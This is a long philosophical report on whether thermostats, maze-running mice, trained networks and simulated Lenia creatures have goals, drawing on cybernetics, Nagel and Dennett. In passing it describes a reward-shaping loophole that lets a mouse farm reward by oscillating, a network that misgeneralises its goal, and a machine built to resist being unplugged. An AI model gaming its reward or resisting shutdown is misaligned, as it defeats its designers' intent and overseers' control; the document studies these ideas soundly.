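# Whether simple goal-directed systems have goals, and whether those goals are aligned with human goals

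## What a simple goal-directed system is, and what is being asked about it

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. People and animals are the familiar cases, but the description also seems to fit much simpler things, such as a thermostat that holds a room at a set temperature, a program that walks a maze, or an algorithm that ranks posts by the clicks they are likely to draw. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether such systems really have goals. The disagreement also matters in artificial intelligence (AI), because many researchers fear systems that are good at pursuing goals people do not share. The survey *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* observes that common scenarios of AI catastrophe assume misaligned goals, which leaves open what a goal is and what it means to pursue one.

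### A thermostat and a mouse

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy described a simple thermostat. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and leaves it as it is in between. With the dial at 20 degrees, all its behaviour fits in a small table.

| Room temperature | Heating at present | Output |
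|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or lower | on or off | on |
| between 19 and 21 degrees | on | on |
| between 19 and 21 degrees | off | off |
| 21 degrees or higher | on or off | off |

The same device can be described more briefly as keeping the room near 20 degrees. Both descriptions fit everything the thermostat does in ordinary use. The table is exact and the goal is vaguer, but the goal also applies to thermostats with quite different parts inside, which McCarthy saw as one advantage. He credited the device with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, while conceding that nobody needs these to understand a thermostat. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a similar example in Fahrenheit in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. Instead of saying that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, one can say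 that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and explain everything without mentioning 68 as a goal. McCarthy still thought it legitimate to say that the thermostat has a goal, but Bennett thinks it false in a case like this, where one mechanism accounts for all the behaviour.

The other standard example is a simulated mouse in a gridworld, a small board of squares on which it moves one step at a time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple version. The mouse starts in the middle, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then steps left or right. If it steps towards the cheese every time, most people would say that it is trying to get the cheese. One could also describe its behaviour with a two-row table that lists which way it steps for each position of the cheese.

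### Policies, utilities and rewards

A policy is the rule that gives a system's output, or the probability of each output, for every input or history of inputs. The thermostat's table is its policy. The definition has to include histories because some outputs depend on earlier inputs. At 20 degrees, for example, the thermostat's output depends on whether the heating is already on, which depends on how warm the room was earlier. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines policies over histories partly for this reason, while introductory treatments such as MIT's *Reinforcement Learning* use only a mapping from the current state to an action.

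A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or histories, with higher numbers for those the system is taken to prefer. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With two possible inputs and two possible steps, the mouse has only four deterministic policies. The expected utility of each is easy to calculate by averaging over the two cheese positions.

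| Policy | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | left | right | +1 |
| Always left | left | left | 0 |
| Always right | right | right | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | right | left | −1 |

A mouse that steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher than it, and for this utility function the optimal policy is the one in the top row. The particular numbers mean little. If the cheese is worth 10 and missing it 0, the four policies score 10, 5, 5 and 0, which puts them in the same order. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, take the general point from classical decision theory that two utility functions can assign quite different numbers to the same outcome and still express the same preference.

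A system can also have a goal and follow an optimal policy, yet fail to reach the goal. In an example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the mouse is on ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left succeeds with probability 0.3. The optimal policy is therefore to choose right, but the mouse still misses the cheese three times in ten.

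In a larger maze, it is convenient to use a reward function, which is a utility function given step by step. The system counts as maximising the total reward over time. In the cheese maze of *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011), the mouse gets −1 for entering an empty cell, −10 for hitting a wall and +10 for finding the cheese. If the cheese is four moves away, the direct route scores 10 − 3 = 7, a six-move detour scores 5, and the direct route with one bump into a wall scores −3. A designer can also give +1 for the cheese and nothing for anything else. Every route that reaches the cheese would then score the same, so designers usually discount rewards that arrive later. With a discount of a tenth per move, cheese after four moves is worth about 0.66 and after six about 0.53, so this reward function also favours the shortest path. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax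 Regret* (2025) describes the optimal policy in a maze with the +1 reward as following any shortest path to the cheese.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, works out the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. These conditions exclude some preferences that are easy to state. Abel and Ho report a theorem that, in any standard finite environment, there is a way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward based only on the current situation can reproduce.

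The four-policy mouse shows how this happens. Suppose somebody wants the mouse to ignore the cheese, and so accepts "always left" and "always right" and rejects the other two policies. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of cheese position and step. The two accepted policies together use each combination exactly once, and so do the two rejected ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total score whatever the numbers are, and the accepted policies cannot both score higher than both rejected ones. Rewards remain a very useful notation for goals, but having a goal is not quite the same as maximising a reward.

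### Terminal and instrumental goals

A system pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps the system reach another goal. If the only way to the cheese is through a doorway, reaching the doorway is an instrumental goal for a mouse whose terminal goal is the cheese. If the cheese is instead on the mouse's side of the doorway, the mouse has no reason to go to the doorway.

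But while the doorway is the only route, an observer has little evidence of whether the system is aiming for the doorway or for what lies beyond it. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a system's decisions can affect the final outcome only through some intermediate state, then by their measure the decisions look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. They call these intermediate goals pseudo-terminal goals. The result also means that an observer need not watch a system forever to find evidence of long-range goals, because a system that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow.

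Designers sometimes reward an instrumental goal directly to guide the system toward its final goal, but this can produce the wrong behavior. Suppose the mouse gets +1 for every step closer to the cheese and loses nothing for a step away. It can then move back and forth, getting +1 every two moves, and given enough time it collects more reward this way than by eating the cheese. Abel and Ho give the human example of a marathon runner who tries to beat the previous day's time and attaches no penalty to slowing down. The runner's optimal plan is to repeatedly get slower and then improve. Designers can fix this by penalizing each step back by as much as they reward the step forward, which leaves the original optimal policy unchanged.

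### What "simple" covers

In this report, a system counts as simple if its mapping from inputs to outputs is fixed, whether an engineer wrote the mapping or a training process produced it. It should also have at most one steady goal and little or no model of people. A thermostat easily qualifies. Its owner can turn the dial, but at any setting it does one thing.

According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that performs competently across a wide enough range of requested goals must contain a model of its environment. The thermostat and the mouse with a two-row table don't need such a model.

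Under some definitions, simple systems are not agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves the word for systems that generate their policies as they go, which excludes any system with a fixed policy. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If an ordinary thermostat's heater were replaced with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Similarly, if the cheese moved from mostly on the right to mostly on the left, a trained mouse with a fixed policy would keep going right until somebody retrained it. Neither is an agent by itself under this definition, although either may be part of an agent that includes the process that made it. Part of the dispute is whether a system that fails these tests can still have a goal.

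Requiring a system to have one steady goal is an idealisation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. After training, the network is as fixed as the thermostat's table, though far too large to write out in that form. When the cheese is placed elsewhere, the same network heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the top-right corner in others, and features of the maze help to predict which. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context.

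### Three questions

People discussing systems like these tend to conflate three questions: whether the system has a goal at all, what the goal is if it has one, and how that goal relates to human interests.

The thermostat can be described equally well in two ways, which raises the question of whether it has a goal. One well-known answer is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has goals if one can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Goal-directedness may also be a matter of degree, and MacDermott and colleagues ask to what extent a system has it. They distinguish this question from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward function that a system appears to maximise. Using that method means assuming there is a goal to find. One can also suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is.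 Their example is a content recommender that seems to be influencing its users' preferences, when nobody has a clear idea in what direction.

It can be hard to tell which goal a system has, even when everyone agrees that it has one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse is after a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later, and whether its real goal might be to stave off hunger. Similarly, a tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin.

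A system's goal and a human goal are aligned if serving one tends to serve the other, opposed if serving one tends to harm the other, and orthogonal if serving one does neither on average. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates why the goal matters with the example of a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb.

To judge whether a system's goal is aligned with human interests, we must first settle, at least provisionally, that it has a goal and what that goal is. Suppose the gridworld is a kitchen with one piece of cheese on the floor, in the top-right corner, and somebody claims that the mouse's goal is harmless to the family who live there. If the goal is that piece of cheese, the claim is probably true. If the goal is any cheese at all, the family's lunch is at risk. If the goal is the corner, the lunch is safe unless somebody leaves it there. All three goals produce the same steps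 when there is only one piece of cheese in the room. If the mouse has only a table of responses and no goal, there is nothing to compare with what the family wants. We can, however, identify a system's goal without knowing what people want. For example, we can know that a thermostat's goal is 20 degrees without knowing whether the people in the room would prefer 17.

A thermostat can largely be judged by its effects, without reference to goals. If a stuck switch overheats a nursery, people can see the harm without settling a question in the philosophy of mind. The complete table is available, so anyone can check what the device will do at any temperature. The maze-solving system has 3.5 million parameters and can face an endless supply of new mazes, so nobody can check its behaviour in the same way. A claim about its goal therefore serves as a prediction about mazes that nobody has run, and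 calling the goal aligned relies on that prediction. Even someone who thinks a goal is only a handy summary of behaviour can call one aligned, provided that the summary stays accurate in situations where people have something to lose.

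## Goals as self-correction, and the objection that the purpose belongs to the maker

An early argument that a thermostat has a goal came from the study of automatic control. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that some machines have purposes in the same sense as animals. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It counts behaviour as purposeful if the behaviour can be interpreted as directed at a goal, which is a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo's goal, for example, is contact with a ship.

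The definition excludes many machines. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve the purpose of the person who fires it, but it can also be fired at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a torpedo that steers itself towards ships intrinsically purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it operates. They conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition is vague. Their more precise idea was that purposeful systems correct their own errors.

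### How the correction works

In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next. In McCarthy's thermostat, for example, the dial is set to 20 degrees. When the room cools to 19, a temperature-sensitive part closes a switch and the heater comes on. The heater warms the air, which acts on the same part, and at 21 degrees the switch opens and the heater stops. The room then begins to cool again. If somebody opens a window, the room reaches 19 sooner and the heater runs for longer. The device responds only to the temperature and doesn't detect the window.

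A homing torpedo works in a similar way. Suppose its sensor picks up a ship ten degrees to the left. The rudder turns the torpedo left, then straightens as the angle to the ship shrinks. If the ship changes course, the angle grows again and so does the correction.

Some purposeful behaviour gets no feedback along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is probably too fast for the frog to adjust it by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues still call the strike purposeful, because signals from the fly direct it before it starts. The gridworld mouse that sees the cheese and takes a single step is like the frog. A mouse in a larger maze that observes its position after every move is more like the torpedo. Neither mouse needs foresight to be purposeful in the 1943 paper's sense, which covers both an amoeba that merely follows whatever it is reacting to and a cat that runs towards where its prey is about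 to be.

Feedback can also make a system miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots by more each time it corrects itself. Suppose the machine is 8 metres to the left of the light. If each correction moves it by half its error, it will be 4 metres away, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, it will be 12 metres to the right, then 18 to the left, then 27 to the right. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. These patients are plainly trying to drink, so a good account of goals has to allow for systems that keep correcting themselves but never reach their target.

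### Tests for a goal

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), thought the 1943 paper's definitions were too loose. The paper counts any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and Taylor pointed out that a still object then behaves whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation", its word for the relation between a system and its goal.

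Later writers, including Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, looked for tests that would depend less on interpretation. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) summarises the two main tests. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise divert it from the outcome. A falcon passes both tests, since it heads for prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. A thermostat also passes both, since the winter room it controls ends up between 19 and 21 degrees whether it starts at 10 or 25, and returns to that range after somebody opens and shuts a window.

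Nagel made the tests more formal. He described a system by the states of its parts and picked out one overall condition, G. The system is directed towards G if, when a change in one part would otherwise take it out of G, the other parts change in ways that keep it in G or return it there. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates this with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks, the kidneys remove water faster. If it sweats, the muscles release more water into the blood.

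The wider the range of changes a system can compensate for, the more strongly it is directed towards G. A thermostat with a powerful heater can compensate for colder nights than one with a weak heater, so it is more strongly directed towards G. An observer can run these tests without opening the device, and the definition doesn't use words such as "goal" or "purpose". This mattered to Nagel because he wanted to show that talk of goals could in principle be replaced by talk of mechanisms.

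### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also passes both tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if somebody pushes it. A pendulum in a gusty room behaves in much the same way. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium passes the tests.

One response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only very weakly. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, takes this option seriously, since the tests already allow for degrees and the marble copes with only a narrow range of disturbances. Bedau rejects it because "goal-directed" would then apply to almost everything. He adds that the tests would give the wrong goals for faulty systems. If a thermostat with a damaged sensor reliably holds the room at 25 degrees while the dial is set to 20, the tests imply that its goal is 25.

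Nagel himself responded by requiring that the parts of a goal-directed system be able to vary independently. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. If somebody disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two go together only because somebody has connected them. The marble's displacement and the force that pushes it back cannot vary independently, because the laws of motion tie them together.

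Bedau tries out several readings of this condition and related ones, and finds a problem with each.

| Proposed requirement | Problem case |
|---|---|
| The system depends on at least two independent variables | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies |
| The independent restoring forces also work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
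| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they match one to the other |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent, apart from the balance that the system's own structure produces | The marble qualifies, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
| The link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum qualifies |

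These cases are a strong argument against using independence or complexity to exclude the marble, but a weaker one against the original idea of feedback. *Teleology* notes that marbles and pendulums clearly aren't feedback mechanisms, and that adding a magnet or rubber band doesn't make them so. No part of the bowl detects how far the marble is from the bottom and adjusts something else in response.

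The 1943 paper has another way to exclude the marble, which the later tests dropped. It counts behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the system supplies its own energy. A thermostat and its heater together meet this condition, but the marble does not, because it gets its energy from whoever pushes it. Rosenblueth and Wiener did not keep to this condition. According to *Teleology*, by 1950 they seemed happy to call even a magnetic compass goal-directed.

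### Searching for what does not exist

Suppose chemists spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist. They clearly have a goal, but no route leads to it, so their search can't be plastic in the required sense. A nonexistent element can't send them signals either. Taylor raised this problem in 1950, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it with examples from animal behaviour. In one, a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. We want to say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its behaviour so far fits other goals equally well.

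The natural repair is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. This helps, but Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the owner offers salmon just as the mouse emerges, and the cat ignores the mouse even though it was waiting for one. One could specify that nothing must interfere with the cat's goal, but that puts the word "goal" back into the definition, and a list of every possible interference would be endless.

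Tugby also asks what makes such claims true. If the cat would chase the mouse because it wants to catch it, then the goal explains the behaviour and can't just be a summary of it. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real disposition of a system, in the way that a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. This would explain how a system can have a goal it never achieves, but it is less clear that the suggestion works for goals that are impossible to achieve.

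The repair seems to work better for simple machines than for cats. A torpedo launched into an empty sea has no ship to aim at, but its wiring determines which way it would turn if its sensor picked one up. We can explain this without mentioning goals, and the torpedo can't be distracted, as a cat can be by salmon. But a version of Scheffler's cream objection remains. The same wiring would steer the torpedo towards a decoy that produced the right signal, so facts about what it would do don't establish whether its goal is the ship or the signal.

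### Goals as stable states

The marble raises a different difficulty if the dish has two hollows with a ridge between them. The marble settles in the hollow on the side where it is released. It returns there after a gentle push, but a hard push sends it over the ridge into the other hollow, where it stays. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, the system is directed towards both hollows. But the tests don't determine whether it has two goals, a single goal of being in a hollow, or a goal that changes when the marble crosses the ridge.

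Dynamical systems theory describes such cases more neatly. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system settles into, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead there. The dish has two attractors, and the ridge divides their basins. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) proposes that a goal is an attractor that is far from equilibrium. It argues that this explains why goal-directed systems are plastic and persistent and why they use negative feedback, without invoking conscious intention or causes in the future.

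A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing supply of energy to stay as it is. A room at 20 degrees in winter is an example, since it cools when the heating fails. The marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom of the bowl, so Heylighen can exclude it. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from his research group CLEA in Brussels, lists the thermostat among goal-directed systems, alongside hearts and immune cells.

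Some odd cases still meet the energy condition. A candle flame, for example, needs a steady supply of fuel and recovers after a light draught. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show this kind of stability, and conclude that returning to a preferred state isn't enough to make something an agent.

### Simulated creatures that keep their shape

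*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of goals as attractors to patterns in Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the same rule updates each cell according to the values around it. Some rules produce clusters of active cells that keep their shape as they move across the grid, and researchers call these creatures.

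Cool and colleagues added blind regions, from which no information reached the surrounding cells. They placed four creatures in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions, and ran each simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions or skirt along their edges, although nobody had designed them to avoid anything. The fourth usually died when it met one.

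To find out why the creatures turned, the researchers put a small blind patch at each point on each creature's body. From 5,400 snapshots of each creature in normal conditions, they worked out its typical pattern of cell values and the furthest it strayed from that pattern. They counted a creature as recovered once its average distance from the typical pattern, over five consecutive frames, was back within the normal range.

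Patches on the right side of a creature generally made it turn left, and patches on the left made it turn right. The places where a patch caused a large turn were next to places where a patch killed the creature or permanently changed its form. Large turns happened only when the creature had been badly distorted and took a long time to recover. Cool and colleagues explain that the creature's attractor includes the same shape facing in every direction, so after a disturbance that nearly destroys it, the creature can regain its shape without regaining its heading.

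Cool and colleagues suggest that the creatures' goal is perhaps to persist as a recognisable pattern, and that avoiding blind regions is a by-product, though someone who saw only the creatures' paths might well conclude that avoidance was the goal. The fragile fourth creature would then have the same goal as the others, but could recover from far fewer disturbances. So the attractor is the candidate goal, and the size of its basin roughly indicates how robustly the system pursues it.

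The study covers only four creatures and one kind of disturbance, and the attractor alone doesn't explain everything the creatures did. A creature could have its own shape as an attractor and still turn towards blind regions. Cool and colleagues accept that the creatures could have turned in a different direction, and they can't yet predict from a rule whether its creatures will avoid blind regions.

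They also disagree with Heylighen about energy. Lenia has no obvious energy variable, so his condition excludes the creatures however elaborate their behaviour. They would prefer to rank the ball in the bowl and the creatures on a single scale, based on how complex a system's attractors are. That would remove the sharp line between marbles and thermostats. The line is worth keeping if we want "goal-directed" to apply only to a limited class of things, but it matters less if we only want to compare how well systems recover.

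### Whose purpose it is

Bedau thinks all these attempts to exclude the marble miss the relevant difference, which is that its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anyone. He imagines a creature with a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now benefits the creature and is part of a goal-directed system. The same is true if a person uses a marble and bowl to check whether a surface is stable.

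Bedau holds that only things with interests of their own can benefit from anything. Water is good for a plant, which can do well or badly regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool. A thermostat seems closer to the whirlpool, because keeping a room at 20 degrees benefits the people in it, but it's hard to see how it benefits the thermostat.

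This leads to the objection that a machine's goal is only derived, because the machine has it only if its maker or user has a purpose for it. López-Díaz and Gershenson attribute to Daniel Nicholson the view that a hammer or thermostat gets its function from a user or designer, while an organism's purpose is internal. The organisational school in the philosophy of biology, which includes Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, explains what makes an organism's purpose internal.

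1. A system has a goal of its own only if something about the system itself, and not just an outsider's interest in it, makes some states count as success and others as failure.
2. An organism's parts produce and maintain one another, and they can keep working only while the whole survives. Its own organisation therefore makes survival count as success.
3. A thermostat doesn't produce or maintain its parts, and they don't depend on the room being at 20 degrees. That temperature counts as success only because somebody wants it.
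4. An organism therefore has goals of its own, while a thermostat's goal is derived.

The candle flame complicates the second premise, because it helps to sustain itself by melting the wax that feeds it. According to *Teleology*, Mossio and colleagues require both a self-sustaining loop and "organizational differentiation", roughly a division of labour among parts that the system itself maintains. The third premise is true of thermostats, but it might not be true of every machine. López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves say that internal purpose isn't enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

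The Lenia creatures don't fit a simple contrast between organisms and tools. They maintain their own form, and nobody gave them that purpose, so it is hard to say that their goal belongs to a maker. But they can't repair or change the rule that governs them. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider this an important limit because they contrast systems confined to rules fixed from outside with systems that can rebuild the constraints they work under.

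Defenders of the cybernetic account can reject the first premise. They hold that a system's goal depends on how it is organised now, and that its history only explains how it came to be organised that way. Tugby sets out their reasons for thinking that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a particular goal. A system that came together by accident could correct itself in just the same way, and a machine can pursue something its designer never intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a weapon that turns out to hunt innocent people.

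This reply is convincing as far as prediction goes. If two thermostats are physically identical but one came together by chance in a scrapyard, both will heat a cold room in the same way, so calling one goal derived and the other accidental doesn't help us predict the temperature. But origin still matters when we ask whether a machine is working properly. The damaged thermostat that holds the room at 25 degrees is faulty because its owner wanted 20, and we can't learn that from its present behaviour alone.

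The reply doesn't show that thermostats and organisms differ only in their history. An animal has to find food and escape danger to stay alive, while a thermostat does nothing to stop somebody from unplugging it. This difference in behavior would remain even if we agreed that both have goals in the full sense. It also doesn't depend on who made them, since an engineer could build a machine that resists being unplugged by protecting its own power supply, even though its goal would be derived.

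## Goals as useful descriptions of behaviour

The scrapyard thermostat and the identical factory-made one will heat the same cold room, which raises the question of what people gain by saying that either has a goal. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) made prediction the test. He was interested in systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. For this purpose, it did not matter what the systems were made of, where they came from or whether they were conscious.

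### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Somebody who wants to know its next move can choose among three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, one predicts the computer's move from the state of every part and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. From the design stance, one assumes that each part works as designed, then traces the program step by step. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational player. One asks what it wants (checkmate, and pieces along the way) and what information it has (the position on the board), then predicts that it will make the best move given both.

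Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds an assumption each time. The physical stance works for broken machines as well as working ones. The design stance fails when a part breaks. The intentional stance fails then too, and also when every part works but the design is poor, for example because the program doesn't check for a certain kind of attack. The same person can use all three, taking the physical stance to repair the computer, the design stance to improve it and the intentional stance to play against it.

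People also ordinarily use the intentional stance to predict what animals will do. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, even if we know nothing about its brain or training. If it ran to the cat, we would first wonder whether it had failed to see the cat, and only later whether it wanted something strange. Dennett conceded that this reasoning is circular, because we use desires to infer beliefs and beliefs to infer desires. But he thought we could constrain our guesses by considering what the animal needs to survive, looking for regularities in its behaviour, and assuming that evolution designed it well.

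In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) concluded that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if treating it as though it has them predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively, and that there is no further test of whether it really has them. He noted that this strategy works a little even for clams, and for lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". He admitted that some of these cases may not be genuine at all, but he thought it hopeless to look for a line between systems that really have desires and systems that are merely convenient to treat that way.

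### Why the thermostat is at the lower limit

Dennett accepted the thermostat as an intentional system, but only barely. One can grant it half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but even this is generous, because nothing in the device distinguishes a room from anything else. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is about a boiler only because somebody attached it to one.

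Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It chooses its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it easier to say what the device's internal states are about, and harder to move it to a water tank without rebuilding it. Dennett saw no point at which it starts to have real beliefs, because he thought thermostats, household robots and people differ enormously, but only in degree.

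The thermostat is also a limiting case because its mechanism is simple enough for an engineer to hold in mind, so the intentional stance saves little work. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes it as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The paper contrasts it with a falling stone, where the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the curve of the stone's path and Newton's laws predict it directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is at the other extreme. The network can play at a high level without looking ahead, so it is as purely reactive as a thermostat. But a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

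In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett argues that describing a system as having goals should do more than save work. His example is an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing that unites these behaviours and sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour, but the goal of getting food does unite them. A thermostat fails this test because a single mechanism already accounts for its behaviour.

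### The triviality objection

Dennett himself raised the objection that if a system has a goal whenever we can predict it by assuming one, then everything has a goal. His example was the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replied that treating the lectern as an agent gives us no predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we picked the belief and desire to match.

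Utility functions let us do the same for any system. Take any policy, and consider all the histories of inputs and outputs that could occur over a fixed period. Define a utility function u as follows.

u(history) = 1 if every output in the history is the one that the policy gives
u(history) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows the policy produces only histories worth 1, so its expected utility is 1. No history is worth more than 1, so no policy can have a higher expected utility. The policy is therefore optimal for u, and the same argument works for any policy.

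In the four-policy mouse example, the mouse that always steps away from the cheese came last when the goal was the cheese. If stepping away from the cheese scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the same mouse gets a perfect score.

The standard example in this debate is a robot that twitches on the floor. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to those exact twitches. If the twitches are truly random, the robot's policy doesn't specify a single output at each step, but it still maximises a utility function that values all histories equally, because every policy does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic result from inverse reinforcement learning that makes the same point: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

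Maximising some utility function therefore can't be what makes a system goal-directed. But Dennett's reply about the lectern still applies. Writing down the tailored utility function requires knowing what the policy does in every situation, and anyone who knows that can already predict the system without the function.

### The argument from coherent choice

The triviality objection became important in AI safety because of an argument that seemed to derive goals from rationality alone. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with tea, they pay for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and have lost three pence. Coherence arguments generalise this example. If an agent's choices don't maximise expected utility for some consistent set of values, in some situations it will do worse by its own standards than it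 could have.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument people built on this. In this argument, advanced AI will tend to avoid choices that are plainly worse by its own standards, so it will roughly maximise expected utility, which amounts to pursuing a goal. A system that pursues a goal much more competently than people do is dangerous if its goal differs from theirs.

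The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered with the construction above, which shows that every behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. This includes behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed, so coherence alone doesn't imply that a system pursues goals. The tea drinker has made a mistake only if they care solely about which drink they are holding. Grace compares them to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they began, with less money, but they wanted a trip to Paris. If an agent can value whole histories, any series of choices that returns it to its starting point may be one it wanted to make.

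In the discussion that followed Grace's essay, Shah accepted that the argument works if one assumes that the system cares about fairly simple things. He objected that this assumes goal-directedness instead of deriving it, but he wasn't claiming that advanced AI will have no goals.

One reply is that a utility function describes a goal only if it makes the system easier to predict. A very short program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every twitch and chose the one with the highest tailored utility would be much longer and no more accurate. For most purposes, though, it is far easier to predict a good chess program by asking what would help it to win than by tracing its code.

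"Easier to predict" can mean that prediction takes a particular observer less effort, or that it takes a shorter program. If it means less effort, whether a system has a goal depends on the observer. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict their laptop best by treating it as having a goal, but only because they don't know how it works. Program length depends less on the observer, though it varies with the programming language by up to the length of a translator from one language to the other. This variation may hardly matter for a complicated system, but for a thermostat it could easily be larger than the difference in length between the descriptions with and without a goal.

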